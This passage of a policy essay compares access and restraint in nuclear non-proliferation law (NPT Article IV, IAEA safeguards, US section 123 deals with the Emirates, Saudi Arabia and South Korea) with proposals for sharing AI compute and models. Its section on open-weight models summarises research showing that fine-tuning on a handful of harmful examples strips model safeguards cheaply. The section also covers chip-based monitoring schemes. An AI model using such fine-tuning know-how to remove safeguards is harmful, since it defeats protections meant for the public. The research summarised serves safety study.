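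Their non-proliferation plan has three parts. The first is to control chips. Governments would track every advanced AI chip, much as they account for fissile material. They would license sales, check buyers and send inspectors to confirm that the chips had not moved. Manufacturers could add features that report a chip's location or disable it if it turns up somewhere unauthorised. The second part is to protect model weights from theft by outsiders and employees, and to stop developers from publishing the weights of models that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. The third is to build safeguards into the models and the services that host them, so that they refuse dangerous requests from the public but allow verified researchers fuller access.

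The proposal has a different target from American chip policy, which is mainly meant to hold back China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence to manage the rivalry between the United States and China. They argue that the two countries share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, just as the Cold War rivals shared one in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Their proposal resembles Trager's small club of authorised states, whose members police everyone else.

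Such a club would need Chinese cooperation on model weights in particular, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If one of them became capable enough to help a terrorist build a weapon, controls on chips would be a weak defence, because running a published model takes few chips.

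## The case for access as a right of every state

States that buy nuclear technology have long objected to the conditions the sellers set. The most persistent objector has been the Non-Aligned Movement, an association of about 120 states, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. Members that joined the NPT promised never to build nuclear weapons and opened their nuclear material to inspection, while five other parties kept their weapons. In return, they were promised peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. In 1995 they agreed to extend the treaty without a time limit, giving up the chance to let it lapse if the other side did not keep its promises.

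Buyer states conclude that suppliers owe them access. The supplier groups meet in private and give most buyers no vote, so new conditions of sale change a contract that the buyers have already carried out. An equal right for all parties would also protect buyers from the suppliers' politics, since suppliers tend to judge friendly governments more leniently than hostile ones.

Supplier governments reply that a country's promise not to build weapons mainly benefits its neighbours, who would otherwise face a new nuclear power, rather than exporters. On this view, each party received the treaty's chief benefit when the states around it joined, so exporters are not obliged to supply reactors or enrichment plants in return for its promise.

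### Does the right cover enrichment and reprocessing?

Article IV protects the right to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes" and does not name specific technologies. The Non-Aligned states read this general wording as including enrichment, because most reactors run on enriched uranium. Daniel Joyner, an American professor of international law, defends a broad reading in *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011). He treats the treaty as a contract in which non-proliferation, peaceful use and disarmament have equal weight, and accuses the nuclear-weapon states of reading it as if non-proliferation came first.

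Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty begins "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right to peaceful nuclear energy, which supports the view that the treaty leaves in place a freedom states already had. On this view, a government that wants to enrich uranium doesn't need to find permission in the text and only has to show that it never agreed to stop.

Christopher Ford, an American diplomat who handled non-proliferation under President George W. Bush, argues for a narrower right in *Nuclear Technology Rights and Wrongs* (2010). He reads Article IV in light of the treaty's main purpose, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and suggests that the article protects only activities that safeguards can keep peaceful. A government with an enrichment plant or a store of separated plutonium could expel the inspectors and make weapons material before anyone could respond.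 Ford's reading excludes activities for which inspection cannot give timely warning.

The negotiating record partly supports both men. The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, had no article on peaceful use. The two governments added one in 1967 after pressure from states without nuclear weapons. Mexico then proposed that countries with the means should have a "duty" to contribute to peaceful programmes elsewhere. The final text keeps much of the Mexican proposal but says more loosely that such countries "shall also co-operate in contributing". Henry Sokolski, an American non-proliferation analyst, says the negotiators rejected proposals to make suppliers share the whole technology of reactors and fuels.

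William Foster led the American disarmament agency during the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1968 he told the Senate that neither uranium enrichment nor stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme would violate Article II of the treaty, so long as both were under safeguards. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the view that the negotiators meant to exclude enrichment.

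Later practice also favours the broad reading. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil have all enriched uranium as non-nuclear-weapon states, and Japan also has reprocessing facilities. Other parties have not treated these plants as violations. But in May 2026 the British delegate told the NPT review conference that the treaty "does not confer a standalone right to uranium enrichment" or to reprocessing, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026). She argued that Article IV creates no automatic entitlement to sensitive technology, because the right depends on conformity with Articles I and II. Britain enriches uranium through Urenco, which it owns jointly with German and Dutch shareholders, so it can hardly object to all enrichment by non-nuclear-weapon states.

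This evidence suggests that the treaty allows a party to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes under inspection. Ford's concern about timing is a strong reason to discourage new plants, but the treaty does not specify how much warning inspectors must have.

### What "in conformity with Articles I and II" excludes

The important limit on a non-nuclear-weapon state is Article II, which forbids it to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons. The treaty does not define manufacture. Foster told the Senate that the purpose of an activity would matter, and that building a prototype explosive or making components usable only in a weapon would count as manufacture.

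In 2026, Iran's delegate told the conference that enrichment to 60 percent was not in itself illegal because the treaty "does not establish any numerical ceiling on uranium enrichment". He was right about the text, which does not prohibit highly enriched fuel for naval or research reactors.

Those who put security first reply that a government's purpose matters. They see a large stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, with no civilian use, as evidence that a government wants the option of a bomb, whatever the treaty says about enrichment levels. But governments then have to agree on another government's intentions, and when they have tried, they have usually divided along political lines. When the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution against Iran, Iran's delegate dismissed it as the product of a narrow, divisive vote.

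Lawyers also disagree on whether a state that breaks its safeguards agreement loses the right. Safeguards come under Article III, which Article IV does not mention. The 2000 review conference partly closed this gap by agreeing that parties must exercise the right in conformity with Articles I, II "and III". International law allows later agreements between a treaty's parties to guide its interpretation, and everyone present supported the 2000 text.

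The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials from Previous Review Conferences* (2026) reproduces the equivalent passage from 2010, which again makes the right subject to Article III. The passage also asks states to respect each country's choices on peaceful nuclear energy and "its fuel cycle policies". Defenders of national enrichment cite these words, which repeat a request in the 1985 review conference's final declaration. The conference president issued the 2010 passage on his own responsibility, as part of a review of the treaty, so it is weaker evidence of agreement. But the parties also adopted an action plan by consensus in 2010, and one of its actions repeats the request to respect fuel cycle policies.

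Even on the broad reading, the UN Security Council can override the right. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. Duties under the UN Charter take priority over duties under other treaties, so the Council could demand this without first deciding what Article IV covered.

### Is there a duty to supply?

Much of the dispute over Article IV concerns the difference between a right to build an enrichment plant and a right to buy one, since a state may have the first without the second. Besides protecting a freedom, the article's second paragraph commits every party to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. The 2010 text goes further and calls on parties to respect the right of all members, developing states in particular, to "full access to nuclear material, equipment and technological information". It also urges preferential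 treatment for non-nuclear-weapon members and the removal of "undue constraints" on cooperation.

Suppliers answer that the word "possible" in Article IV gives them discretion. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help anyone acquire a bomb, and Article III forbids any party to export nuclear material or specialised equipment without safeguards. An exporter that doubts a buyer has to weigh these duties against its promise to cooperate. No international court has settled how far that discretion extends, and it is hard to read Article IV as requiring a state to sell a particular plant to a particular customer.

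The complaint that suppliers invented their conditions is only partly right. Their most important condition, safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material, went beyond Article III of the NPT when the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted it in 1992. But the treaty's whole membership decided at the 1995 conference that new supply arrangements should require such safeguards "as a necessary precondition", and the 2010 conference text repeated this.

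The complaint is stronger against the Additional Protocol. According to the 2010 text, each state makes a "sovereign decision" on whether to conclude one. A year later the suppliers made the protocol, or an approved regional substitute, a condition for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology. They had good security reasons, since standard inspections are much worse at finding secret plants, but they were requiring something that members had agreed to leave optional.

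### India's exemption

The suppliers then had to defend those conditions after waiving the main one for India, which had never joined the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade between their countries. India would separate its civil and military facilities and place 14 of its 22 reactors, including some still under construction, under IAEA safeguards. Its weapons programme and the other eight reactors would not be inspected.

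This fell well short of safeguards on all nuclear material, so the United States asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group for an exemption. The IAEA's Board approved an inspection agreement with India on 1 August 2008, and the suppliers met in Vienna later that month. Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland, all members of both the NPT and the group, resisted the first American draft. They wanted an end to trade if India tested another weapon, a ban on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology, and regular reviews of whether India was keeping its commitments.

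On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated his country's voluntary moratorium on testing and its policy of not spreading sensitive technology. The next day the group agreed by consensus to the exemption, which allowed suppliers to sell listed goods to India for civil facilities under inspection. The decision was based on India's stated commitments and provided for consultation if circumstances changed, but it did not require trade to end automatically if India conducted a test.

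Non-Aligned members of the NPT regarded India's access to nuclear trade as a reward for staying outside the treaty. They had renounced nuclear weapons to qualify for the trade that India obtained while keeping its weapons. Every government in the suppliers' group belonged to the NPT and had accepted the 1995 precondition. The Non-Aligned group has since called repeatedly for a ban, without exception, on nuclear transfers to states outside the treaty. Critics in supplier countries also objected that India was short of uranium, so imported fuel for its power stations would free more of its own uranium for bombs.

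Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, defended the deal because it brought more Indian reactors under inspection and drew India closer to the wider regime. Other supporters pointed out that India, unlike Pakistan, had no record of selling weapons technology. These are reasonable arguments for basing a supplier's decision on a buyer's conduct, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the rules apply equally. The exemption remains the best evidence for the Non-Aligned view that suppliers adjust their conditions to suit their politics.

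### The chemical and biological conventions

Negotiators borrowed Article IV's language for two later treaties on weapons of mass destruction, the Biological Weapons Convention (opened for signature in 1972) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (1993). Unlike the NPT, both ban the weapons for every member, so neither has a privileged class of armed states.

| | NPT, Article IV | Chemical convention, Article XI | Biological convention, Article X |
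|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange for peaceful purposes | "Fullest possible" | "Fullest possible" | "Fullest possible" |
| Rights of members | Research, production and use of nuclear energy | Research on, production, transfer and use of chemicals | Participation in the exchange |
| Trade restrictions between members | No direct mention | None that are incompatible with the convention's obligations | No direct mention |
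| Routine international inspection | Non-nuclear-weapon states | All members | None |

Article XI of the chemical convention is the strongest of the three for a buyer. Members must not maintain restrictions among themselves, "including those in any international agreements", that are incompatible with their obligations under it and would impede trade or scientific progress in chemistry for peaceful purposes. They also agree to review their national trade rules to make them consistent with the convention.

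The target was the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. In August 1992, during the final negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Australia's ambassador Paul O'Sullivan promised on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for states that joined the convention and fully complied with it. The group still exists, and Iran and other Non-Aligned states have argued ever since that the promise and Article XI require its members to drop their controls on exports to fellow parties.

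Australia Group governments reply that Article XI protects only trade for permitted purposes, and that the convention forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. A licence lets an official check the purpose before the goods leave. The governments also say they refuse few applications. The convention has its own trade controls, including a ban on sending the most dangerous listed chemicals to non-members. The buyers' case is still stronger for chemicals than in the nuclear field, because every member accepts inspection and the 1992 promise was explicit.

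The dispute over biological technology is different because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so an exporter cannot independently confirm that a buyer complies. Non-Aligned states have long asked for a binding agreement that would cover both inspection and the fuller use of Article X, and include a way to challenge export refusals. Negotiators spent years on such a protocol, and the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching violators.

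In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with a deadline of the end of 2025. Its tasks included recommending a mechanism for cooperation and assistance under Article X. In December 2024 governments nearly agreed on a package that combined this mechanism with one for reviewing new science. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027. The last two reviews of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in 2018 and 2023, also ended without agreed documents, mainly because of disputes over Syria.

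### Access at the 2026 NPT conference

Governments could give their interpretations of Article IV at the eleventh NPT review conference, held from 27 April to 22 May 2026. The agenda included the article's phrase "inalienable right", according to briefing material from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, circulated a first draft and four revisions. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reported that most states welcomed the first draft's support for wider access to peaceful uses.

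States disagreed over the wording on export controls. The draft called for eliminating "undue constraints" on nuclear cooperation, which was close to the language of 2010. Canada objected that measures against proliferation were not undue constraints. Norway wanted to delete a sentence from the same paragraph and avoid any suggestion that export controls were a barrier. Japan said controls built the trust that trade required. China supported developing countries that wanted "excessively restrictive and discriminatory" controls removed.

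Cameroon made the most detailed proposals. It asked for clear, non-discriminatory guidelines on transferring small modular reactors, and for technical assistance with no conditions except those related to safeguards. It also wanted any national or multilateral measure that limits the right to peaceful nuclear technology to be justified under the treaty and reviewed periodically by all the parties. Such a review would give buyers a say in rules that suppliers now write alone. Suppliers would probably refuse it, because a decision to withhold an item may rest on secret intelligence that they would not show to 190 other governments.

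Brazil and Argentina had a narrower worry about the draft's call for the "highest levels" of safety and security. Brazil pointed out that governments disagree on what that means, especially when judging another country's programme. If suppliers can keep raising the standard, they can restrict access as effectively as by refusing to supply. Both countries preferred the 2010 phrase, "appropriate and effective levels".

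Iran rejected any conditions on the right, which goes further than the treaty, since Article IV itself ties the right to Articles I and II. The Arab Group asked for less at the plenary on 18 May. It wanted the opening paragraph to follow Article IV and mention the inalienable right "without discrimination" (United Nations, 2026).

Viet then cut the text from 93 operative paragraphs in the second revision to 45 in the third, by Elbahtimy's count in *One Day To Go* (2026). The fourth and last revision was eight pages long and kept peaceful use as one of five themes. Viet dropped most country-specific passages, including those on North Korea and Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, but kept one sentence on Iran.

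That sentence read, "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons." *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) cites diplomats who said the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities. Viet called the sentence "a very important reason" for the impasse, though he said there were difficulties in more than one section.

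Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames the outcome on a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But this dispute was also relevant to Article IV. Iran told the conference that the treaty rests on an assurance that nobody will attack peaceful nuclear facilities. The right to build plants has limited value if a state can lose them to bombing while they are under inspection. The American accusations over inspections and enrichment imply that Iran could not claim the protection due to a peaceful programme.

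The disarmament half of the bargain did no better. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026), an editorial for the Arms Control Association, accuses the five nuclear-weapon states of methodically removing commitments to negotiate. The United Nations account of the drafts supports much of this. The drafts lost their references to the urgency of disarmament and to a successor to the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, along with criticism of new weapons programmes. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned the nuclear-weapon states that they could not assume others would keep their non-proliferation promises regardless. By November Khotcholava (2026), writing about the conference in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026*, still found divisions over peaceful use as well as over disarmament and non-proliferation.

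### The unequal distribution of AI compute

No state has given up anything in exchange for access to AI, so none can argue that a promise of access has been broken. The claim to access has to rest on development and independence. Governments in poorer countries fear that AI will run their schools, hospitals and ministries from computers they do not control, under terms that foreign companies or governments can change.

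Their concern stems from the uneven distribution of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) draws on a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins of public cloud regions, the sites from which large companies rent out computing. Only 39 countries had such a region, and only 30 had one with the graphics processors used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 regions with these processors, and the rest of the world had 52. The study divides the world into a "Compute North" with chips suited to training, a "Compute South" with chips suited only to running models, and a "Compute Desert" with neither.

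Counting regions understates the concentration because it ignores their size. According to data Gomes cites from Epoch AI, a research organisation, the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of large computing clusters in 2025, and China had about 15 percent.

One objection is that such gaps close as technology becomes cheaper. The cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI system, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Gomes accepts the figure but argues that it applies to running finished models. Training remains expensive and concentrated, and buying cheap answers from a foreign service does not give a ministry the ability to adapt a model to its own language and laws.

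Those who put security first reply that export controls explain only part of the inequality. Many countries with few chips could buy more if they had the money, electricity and engineers. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) lists poor infrastructure, gaps in education and weak commercial incentives among the obstacles, alongside governments' desire to control a technology with military uses. A right not to be refused would do little for a country that cannot afford to buy. It would most help richer buyers such as China, the main targets of American controls.

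### UN, Chinese and Indian initiatives

Governments have so far answered the demand for access with voluntary programmes. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping developing countries build AI capacity. In August 2025 it created an independent scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue is open to all member states, and its first two meetings were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It gives countries without frontier AI companies a place to raise questions of access, but it cannot order anyone to share chips or models.

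Funding access is the harder part. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund, with a target of $3 billion in voluntary contributions, to help developing countries get AI skills, data and affordable computing power. IAEA members have faced a similar problem for decades because much of the agency's technical assistance depends on voluntary payments. Cameroon complained at the 2026 NPT conference that this assistance was often underfunded or came with conditions.

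In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that resent American controls. It also serves Chinese interests, because countries that build their services on Chinese models and equipment will depend on Chinese suppliers.

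This series of international AI summits began in 2023 with a focus on safety. India made access the central theme when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed the closing declaration. The declaration and an accompanying Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which encouraged wider access to basic AI resources, were both voluntary. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI, so a binding right of access is unlikely for now.

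Wiaterek and Snoeij suggested in 2025 that India could bargain for better terms on behalf of poorer countries, because it was the largest market open to technology companies and OpenAI's second largest. They doubted that sharing by the leading powers would reduce dependence. Earlier promises to share had disappointed developing countries, which supplied genetic material for medical research but often did not get the resulting vaccines and drugs. They argued that the United States and China may share AI to win allies, much as they use foreign aid, so a government that accepts help may also have to choose a side.

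Officials who favour controls reply that hosted access already gives most countries the benefits they need without the risks of handing over chips or weights. A clinic, for example, can use a model in an American data centre to read scans or translate instructions. But hosted access has the same weakness as imported reactor fuel, because the supplier can raise the price, change the terms or cut off the service. Local control is worth paying for if that happens, and governments disagree about how likely it is.

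### *The Open-Weight Paradox*

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that open-weight models offer the most practical way out of this dependence. A country that cannot train a frontier model can download one, run a smaller version on ordinary servers and adapt it locally. He considers the security case for restricting open models unfair and also mistaken, because without a supervised alternative, users will move to informal tools, foreign cloud services and smuggled chips, where regulators see less of what they do.

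As evidence, he cites American prosecutors' announcement in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. He also notes that the Hugging Face website hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free software lets people run compressed versions on home computers. Finally, he cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by Gartner, a research company, in which 69 percent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

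This evidence shows that people get round restrictions, but not that restrictions make the world less safe overall. The smuggling case concerns chips, and Gartner asked about office staff using public services against company rules, which is very different from a government or terrorist group seeking a dangerous model. A control can lead some users to hide their activity and still reduce the number who obtain the technology. Gomes also cites DeepSeek R1, a strong open-weight model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 despite American chip controls. Its release shows that the controls did not stop the company from building a capable model, but not what the company would have built without them.

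Gomes's strongest argument concerns fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. Critics of open release fear that users will fine-tune models to remove their safeguards. He cites experiments by Qi and colleagues (2024), who weakened the safeguards of both an open model, Llama 2, and a closed one, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo needed only ten harmful examples and cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service. Gomes concludes that limiting downloads does not fix this weakness, because most commercial providers also let customers fine-tune.

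Those who would restrict access on security grounds reply that open and closed models may have similar flaws at release, but a provider can still fix a hosted model after such an attack. It can screen the training examples, test the altered model, or withdraw fine-tuning and close the account. No provider can do this to a copy on someone else's computer. The UK AI Security Institute, which Gomes also cites, found that a few dozen examples could remove protections against tampering within minutes.

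Gomes does not defend unconditional access. He accepts that restrictions can reduce real risks, especially where a model has extreme capabilities, and he proposes to move control from the software to the chips. New chips would carry tamper-resistant components that record how they are used. He suggests three initial rules:

- Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size.
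- The most capable models would run only on verified installations, to prevent unauthorised copying.
- Chips would report their compliance at regular intervals, and lose some functions if they failed to do so.

An international body like the IAEA would check the records and investigate anomalies. It could suspend a violator's certification and refer serious cases to governments, which might then cut off access to compute. Bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur would handle verification in their own regions, to keep rich countries from running the system alone. Disabling a chip remotely would require approval from several parties, and civil society groups could inspect the logs. Gomes concedes that older chips would keep working for years without these components, and that governments could misuse the controls for surveillance or to punish rivals.

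His own evidence shows that the plan would miss the removal of safeguards, which takes too little computing to reach any sensible threshold for recording a training run. A small model can then run on a home computer with no special chip. His second rule also conflicts with open release, because not everybody could download and use a model that works only on verified installations. The plan might make large-scale training visible and give poorer countries a share in supervising it. But for the most capable models, it would replace a right to the weights with permission to run them under inspection.

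## The case for exchanging access for restraint

A supplier that can withhold a technology can also trade it for consent to inspection and a promise not to build weapons. This exchange requires less agreement than a right of access, because neither government has to accept that it owes the other anything. The supplier only has to prefer an inspected reactor to a secret weapons programme, and the buyer only has to prefer getting a reactor soon to building a bomb, which would take years and alarm its neighbours.

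Supporters think that exchanging access for restraint lasts longer than refusing access, because a government that relies on foreign fuel, parts and training risks losing them if it expels inspectors. A government that receives no such help has none to lose by keeping inspectors out. Critics reply that the help may itself teach the buyer's engineers to make weapons material, and that either side may break its promise once it has what it wants.

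### Atoms for Peace and its fuel pool

President Eisenhower proposed the exchange to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Withholding nuclear technology had already failed, since the Soviet Union and Britain had both tested bombs. He suggested that the nuclear powers give a new international agency uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles. The agency would store and guard the material and distribute it for medicine, agriculture and above all electricity generation in regions short of power.

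The pool was meant to produce two kinds of restraint. Material in the agency's store would no longer be available for American or Soviet bombs, and Eisenhower thought the United States could spare more than the Soviet Union because it had more. Countries that drew on the pool would use the material under supervision. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected in 1954 that power reactors would produce plutonium, so the plan could spread the means of making weapons.

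The pool never became important. The United States offered the new agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but few countries asked for any. By then the United States had signed dozens of agreements directly with other governments, which let it choose its customers and set its own terms. Buyers also found these agreements quicker. In the agency's first supply deal, Japan asked for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor and Canada donated it. The agency acted as a broker, and the amounts were far too small to affect anyone's arsenal.

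### The two duties in the IAEA Statute

The exchange remained in the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, which entered into force in 1957. Article II directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity". The agency must also ensure, so far as it can, that nobody uses its help for a military purpose.

The Statute links the two duties through individual projects. A member that wants help applies to the Board of Governors, and the agreement for the project must include safeguards. The agency may then examine the reactor's design, require records, send inspectors and approve the method of any reprocessing. It can also require the member to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency. If the member breaks the agreement, the Board can cut off assistance, demand the material back and refer the case to the Security Council.

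At first, the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards applied only to projects the agency had helped with or activities that governments chose to submit. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) later made restraint a standing legal duty for its non-nuclear-weapon members, whether or not they received help, but suppliers still largely decided how much help to give.

An agency that both promotes nuclear technology and inspects its use has a conflict of interest, because its promotional work increases the amount of material its inspectors must watch. But combining the two duties has a political advantage, because many members neither have nor want nuclear weapons and would have little reason to support an agency that only inspected them.

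### American agreements under section 123

Most American nuclear help still goes through agreements with individual governments. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act sets out what these must contain, and Congress made it much stricter in 1978. The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours tight controls, lists nine conditions, which amount to the following:

- The partner keeps safeguards on the supplied material and equipment permanently.
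- A non-nuclear-weapon state has IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material.
- The partner does not use the supplies for explosives or any other military purpose.
- The United States can demand the supplies back if the partner tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement.
- The partner does not pass anything on without American consent.
- It protects the material against theft.
- It does not enrich or reprocess the material without American consent.
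- It obtains American approval for storing plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
- The same conditions apply to material and facilities that result from the cooperation.

An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect after 90 days of congressional session unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the president can veto. The president can waive a condition, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

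Most of the conditions cover only what the United States supplies and what is produced with it. A partner that obtained uranium and centrifuges elsewhere could enrich without American consent and still comply with the agreement. To close this gap, American negotiators have sometimes asked partners to promise not to enrich or reprocess at all.

In 2009, the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich or reprocess nuclear material on its territory, whatever the material's source, and accepted the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol. American officials came to call these terms the "gold standard". In return, the country got access to American nuclear technology, including parts for the four South Korean reactors it later built at Barakah.

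Of the 26 section 123 agreements in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet the standard, according to the Carnegie Endowment commentary *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard* (Menton, 2026). The Emirates' agreement can be revised if the United States gives a neighbour more permissive terms.

### Saudi Arabia's agreement of July 2026

Saudi Arabia refused the gold standard through more than ten years of talks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*, the country has had a standard safeguards agreement since 2009 but has not adopted the Additional Protocol. In 2018, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same as soon as possible.

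The United States and Saudi Arabia signed an agreement in July 2026 that leaves open whether the Saudis may enrich uranium. Officials from both countries will spend two years studying whether enrichment makes commercial sense. The Saudis may then enrich uranium covered by the agreement only if both governments consent in writing. Enrichment would initially be limited to 5 percent uranium-235, though the limit could rise to 20 percent after a second study. FDD (2026), a Washington research institute, notes that reprocessing also needs prior American approval.

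Important terms remain secret or unsettled. According to press reports, an American company would build and run any enrichment plant as a black box, closed to Saudi staff, but the public text does not include this. If the study finds enrichment unviable, Saudi Arabia could not pursue it alone or with another country for ten years, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why Seoul may not get the Saudi nuclear exception*. The administration sent Congress two confidential letters with the agreement, which may contain the details.

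The two governments negotiated a special safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, in place of the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could visit the sites where Americans and Saudis cooperate at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they were already there. The Arms Control Association reads the text as giving them no right to visit undeclared sites elsewhere in the country. This is a serious weakness, because a government that wanted a bomb would be unlikely to build it where Americans work.

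In effect, the United States accepted less restraint from Saudi Arabia in exchange for more business. Saudi Arabia agreed to partner with "qualified suppliers" for its reactors, fuel and other nuclear work, a category that favours American companies. The Straits Times' *US announces nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia*, a Reuters report, says the reactor construction would be worth tens of billions of dollars and benefit the American firm Westinghouse. The US Energy Department's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also presents the deal as a long commercial partnership.

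Supporters of the deal argue that Saudi Arabia could otherwise turn to Russia or China, which ask for fewer assurances. The argument is plausible for reactors, since Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies have been invited to bid for the first two reactors. It is much less convincing for enrichment. Menton finds that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in transferring enrichment technology to its customers, and the Arms Control Association points out that Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell fuel for the lifetime of a reactor, so the United States may have offered something that no competitor was offering.

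The study could still delay enrichment for a long time. Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term because the country does not yet have a reactor. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), published on 3 December by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, forecast that the agreement would enter into force later that month. President Trump has said the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but its text contains no such condition.

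### South Korea's request

South Korea has a better commercial argument for enrichment. It runs 26 reactors and, counting those it has exported, needs fuel for about 40. Under its current 2015 agreement with the United States, it can enrich uranium only with written American consent and only to below 20 percent. It also needs consent to reprocess spent fuel. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea launches interagency team for U.S. talks on civil uranium enrichment* (2026) reports that the government wants standing approval for both, so that it does not have to ask each time.

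After a summit in October 2025, the United States promised to support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. Formal negotiations on this and other parts of the summit agreement, including nuclear-powered submarines, opened on 2 June 2026 (Park 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). By late October the talks had not produced a new nuclear agreement. An American official quoted in the Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* saw opportunities for cooperation but said there were still "a lot of issues" to work through.

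The three countries' terms compare as follows:

| | United Arab Emirates | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed in 2009 | Signed in July 2026, awaiting entry into force | 2015 agreement, under renegotiation |
| Enrichment | Renounced | Possible to 5%, later 20%, after joint studies and written consent | Below 20% with written consent; seeks standing approval |
| Reprocessing | Renounced | Only with American approval | Only with American consent; seeks standing approval |
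| Additional Protocol | Yes | No; extra inspections at shared sites | Yes |

The United States also wants South Korea's help building nuclear reactors. *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'* (Park, 2026) reports that an American official described Korean companies as nearly essential partners for new reactors in the United States and elsewhere. But South Korea wants to run its own enrichment plant, which would give it more independence than the arrangement reported for Saudi Arabia. It also borders a nuclear-armed enemy, so American officials have to consider that it might one day want its own bomb.

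Each time suppliers relax the conditions of access for one buyer, they find it harder to hold the next buyer to them. Thomas Countryman, who led the American side in the last negotiations with South Korea, told the Korea JoongAng Daily that the Saudi agreement "opens the door for other countries to do the same thing with their friends". The Emirates can now ask to revise the promise they made in 2009.

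### Stafford and Trager's model of an exchange

No court can force either side to keep such a bargain. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask when two rivals would still keep one because breaking it would leave them worse off. They model a race between two states to develop transformative AI, which here means a breakthrough that gives the first state to reach it a lasting advantage.

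One state, the leader, begins some number of discoveries ahead of the other, the laggard. The race then goes through a series of periods:

1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed chance of making a discovery. It also has a fixed chance of causing an accident that harms both states.
3. Each discovery that is new to both states has a fixed chance of being transformative AI. If it is, the race ends, the winner gains a benefit in every later period and the loser pays a cost.
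4. If the race continues, the state that is ahead can share some of its discoveries with the other.

Each discovery also brings in income every period. The two states split the income from discoveries they both have, and the leader keeps all the income from those only it has.

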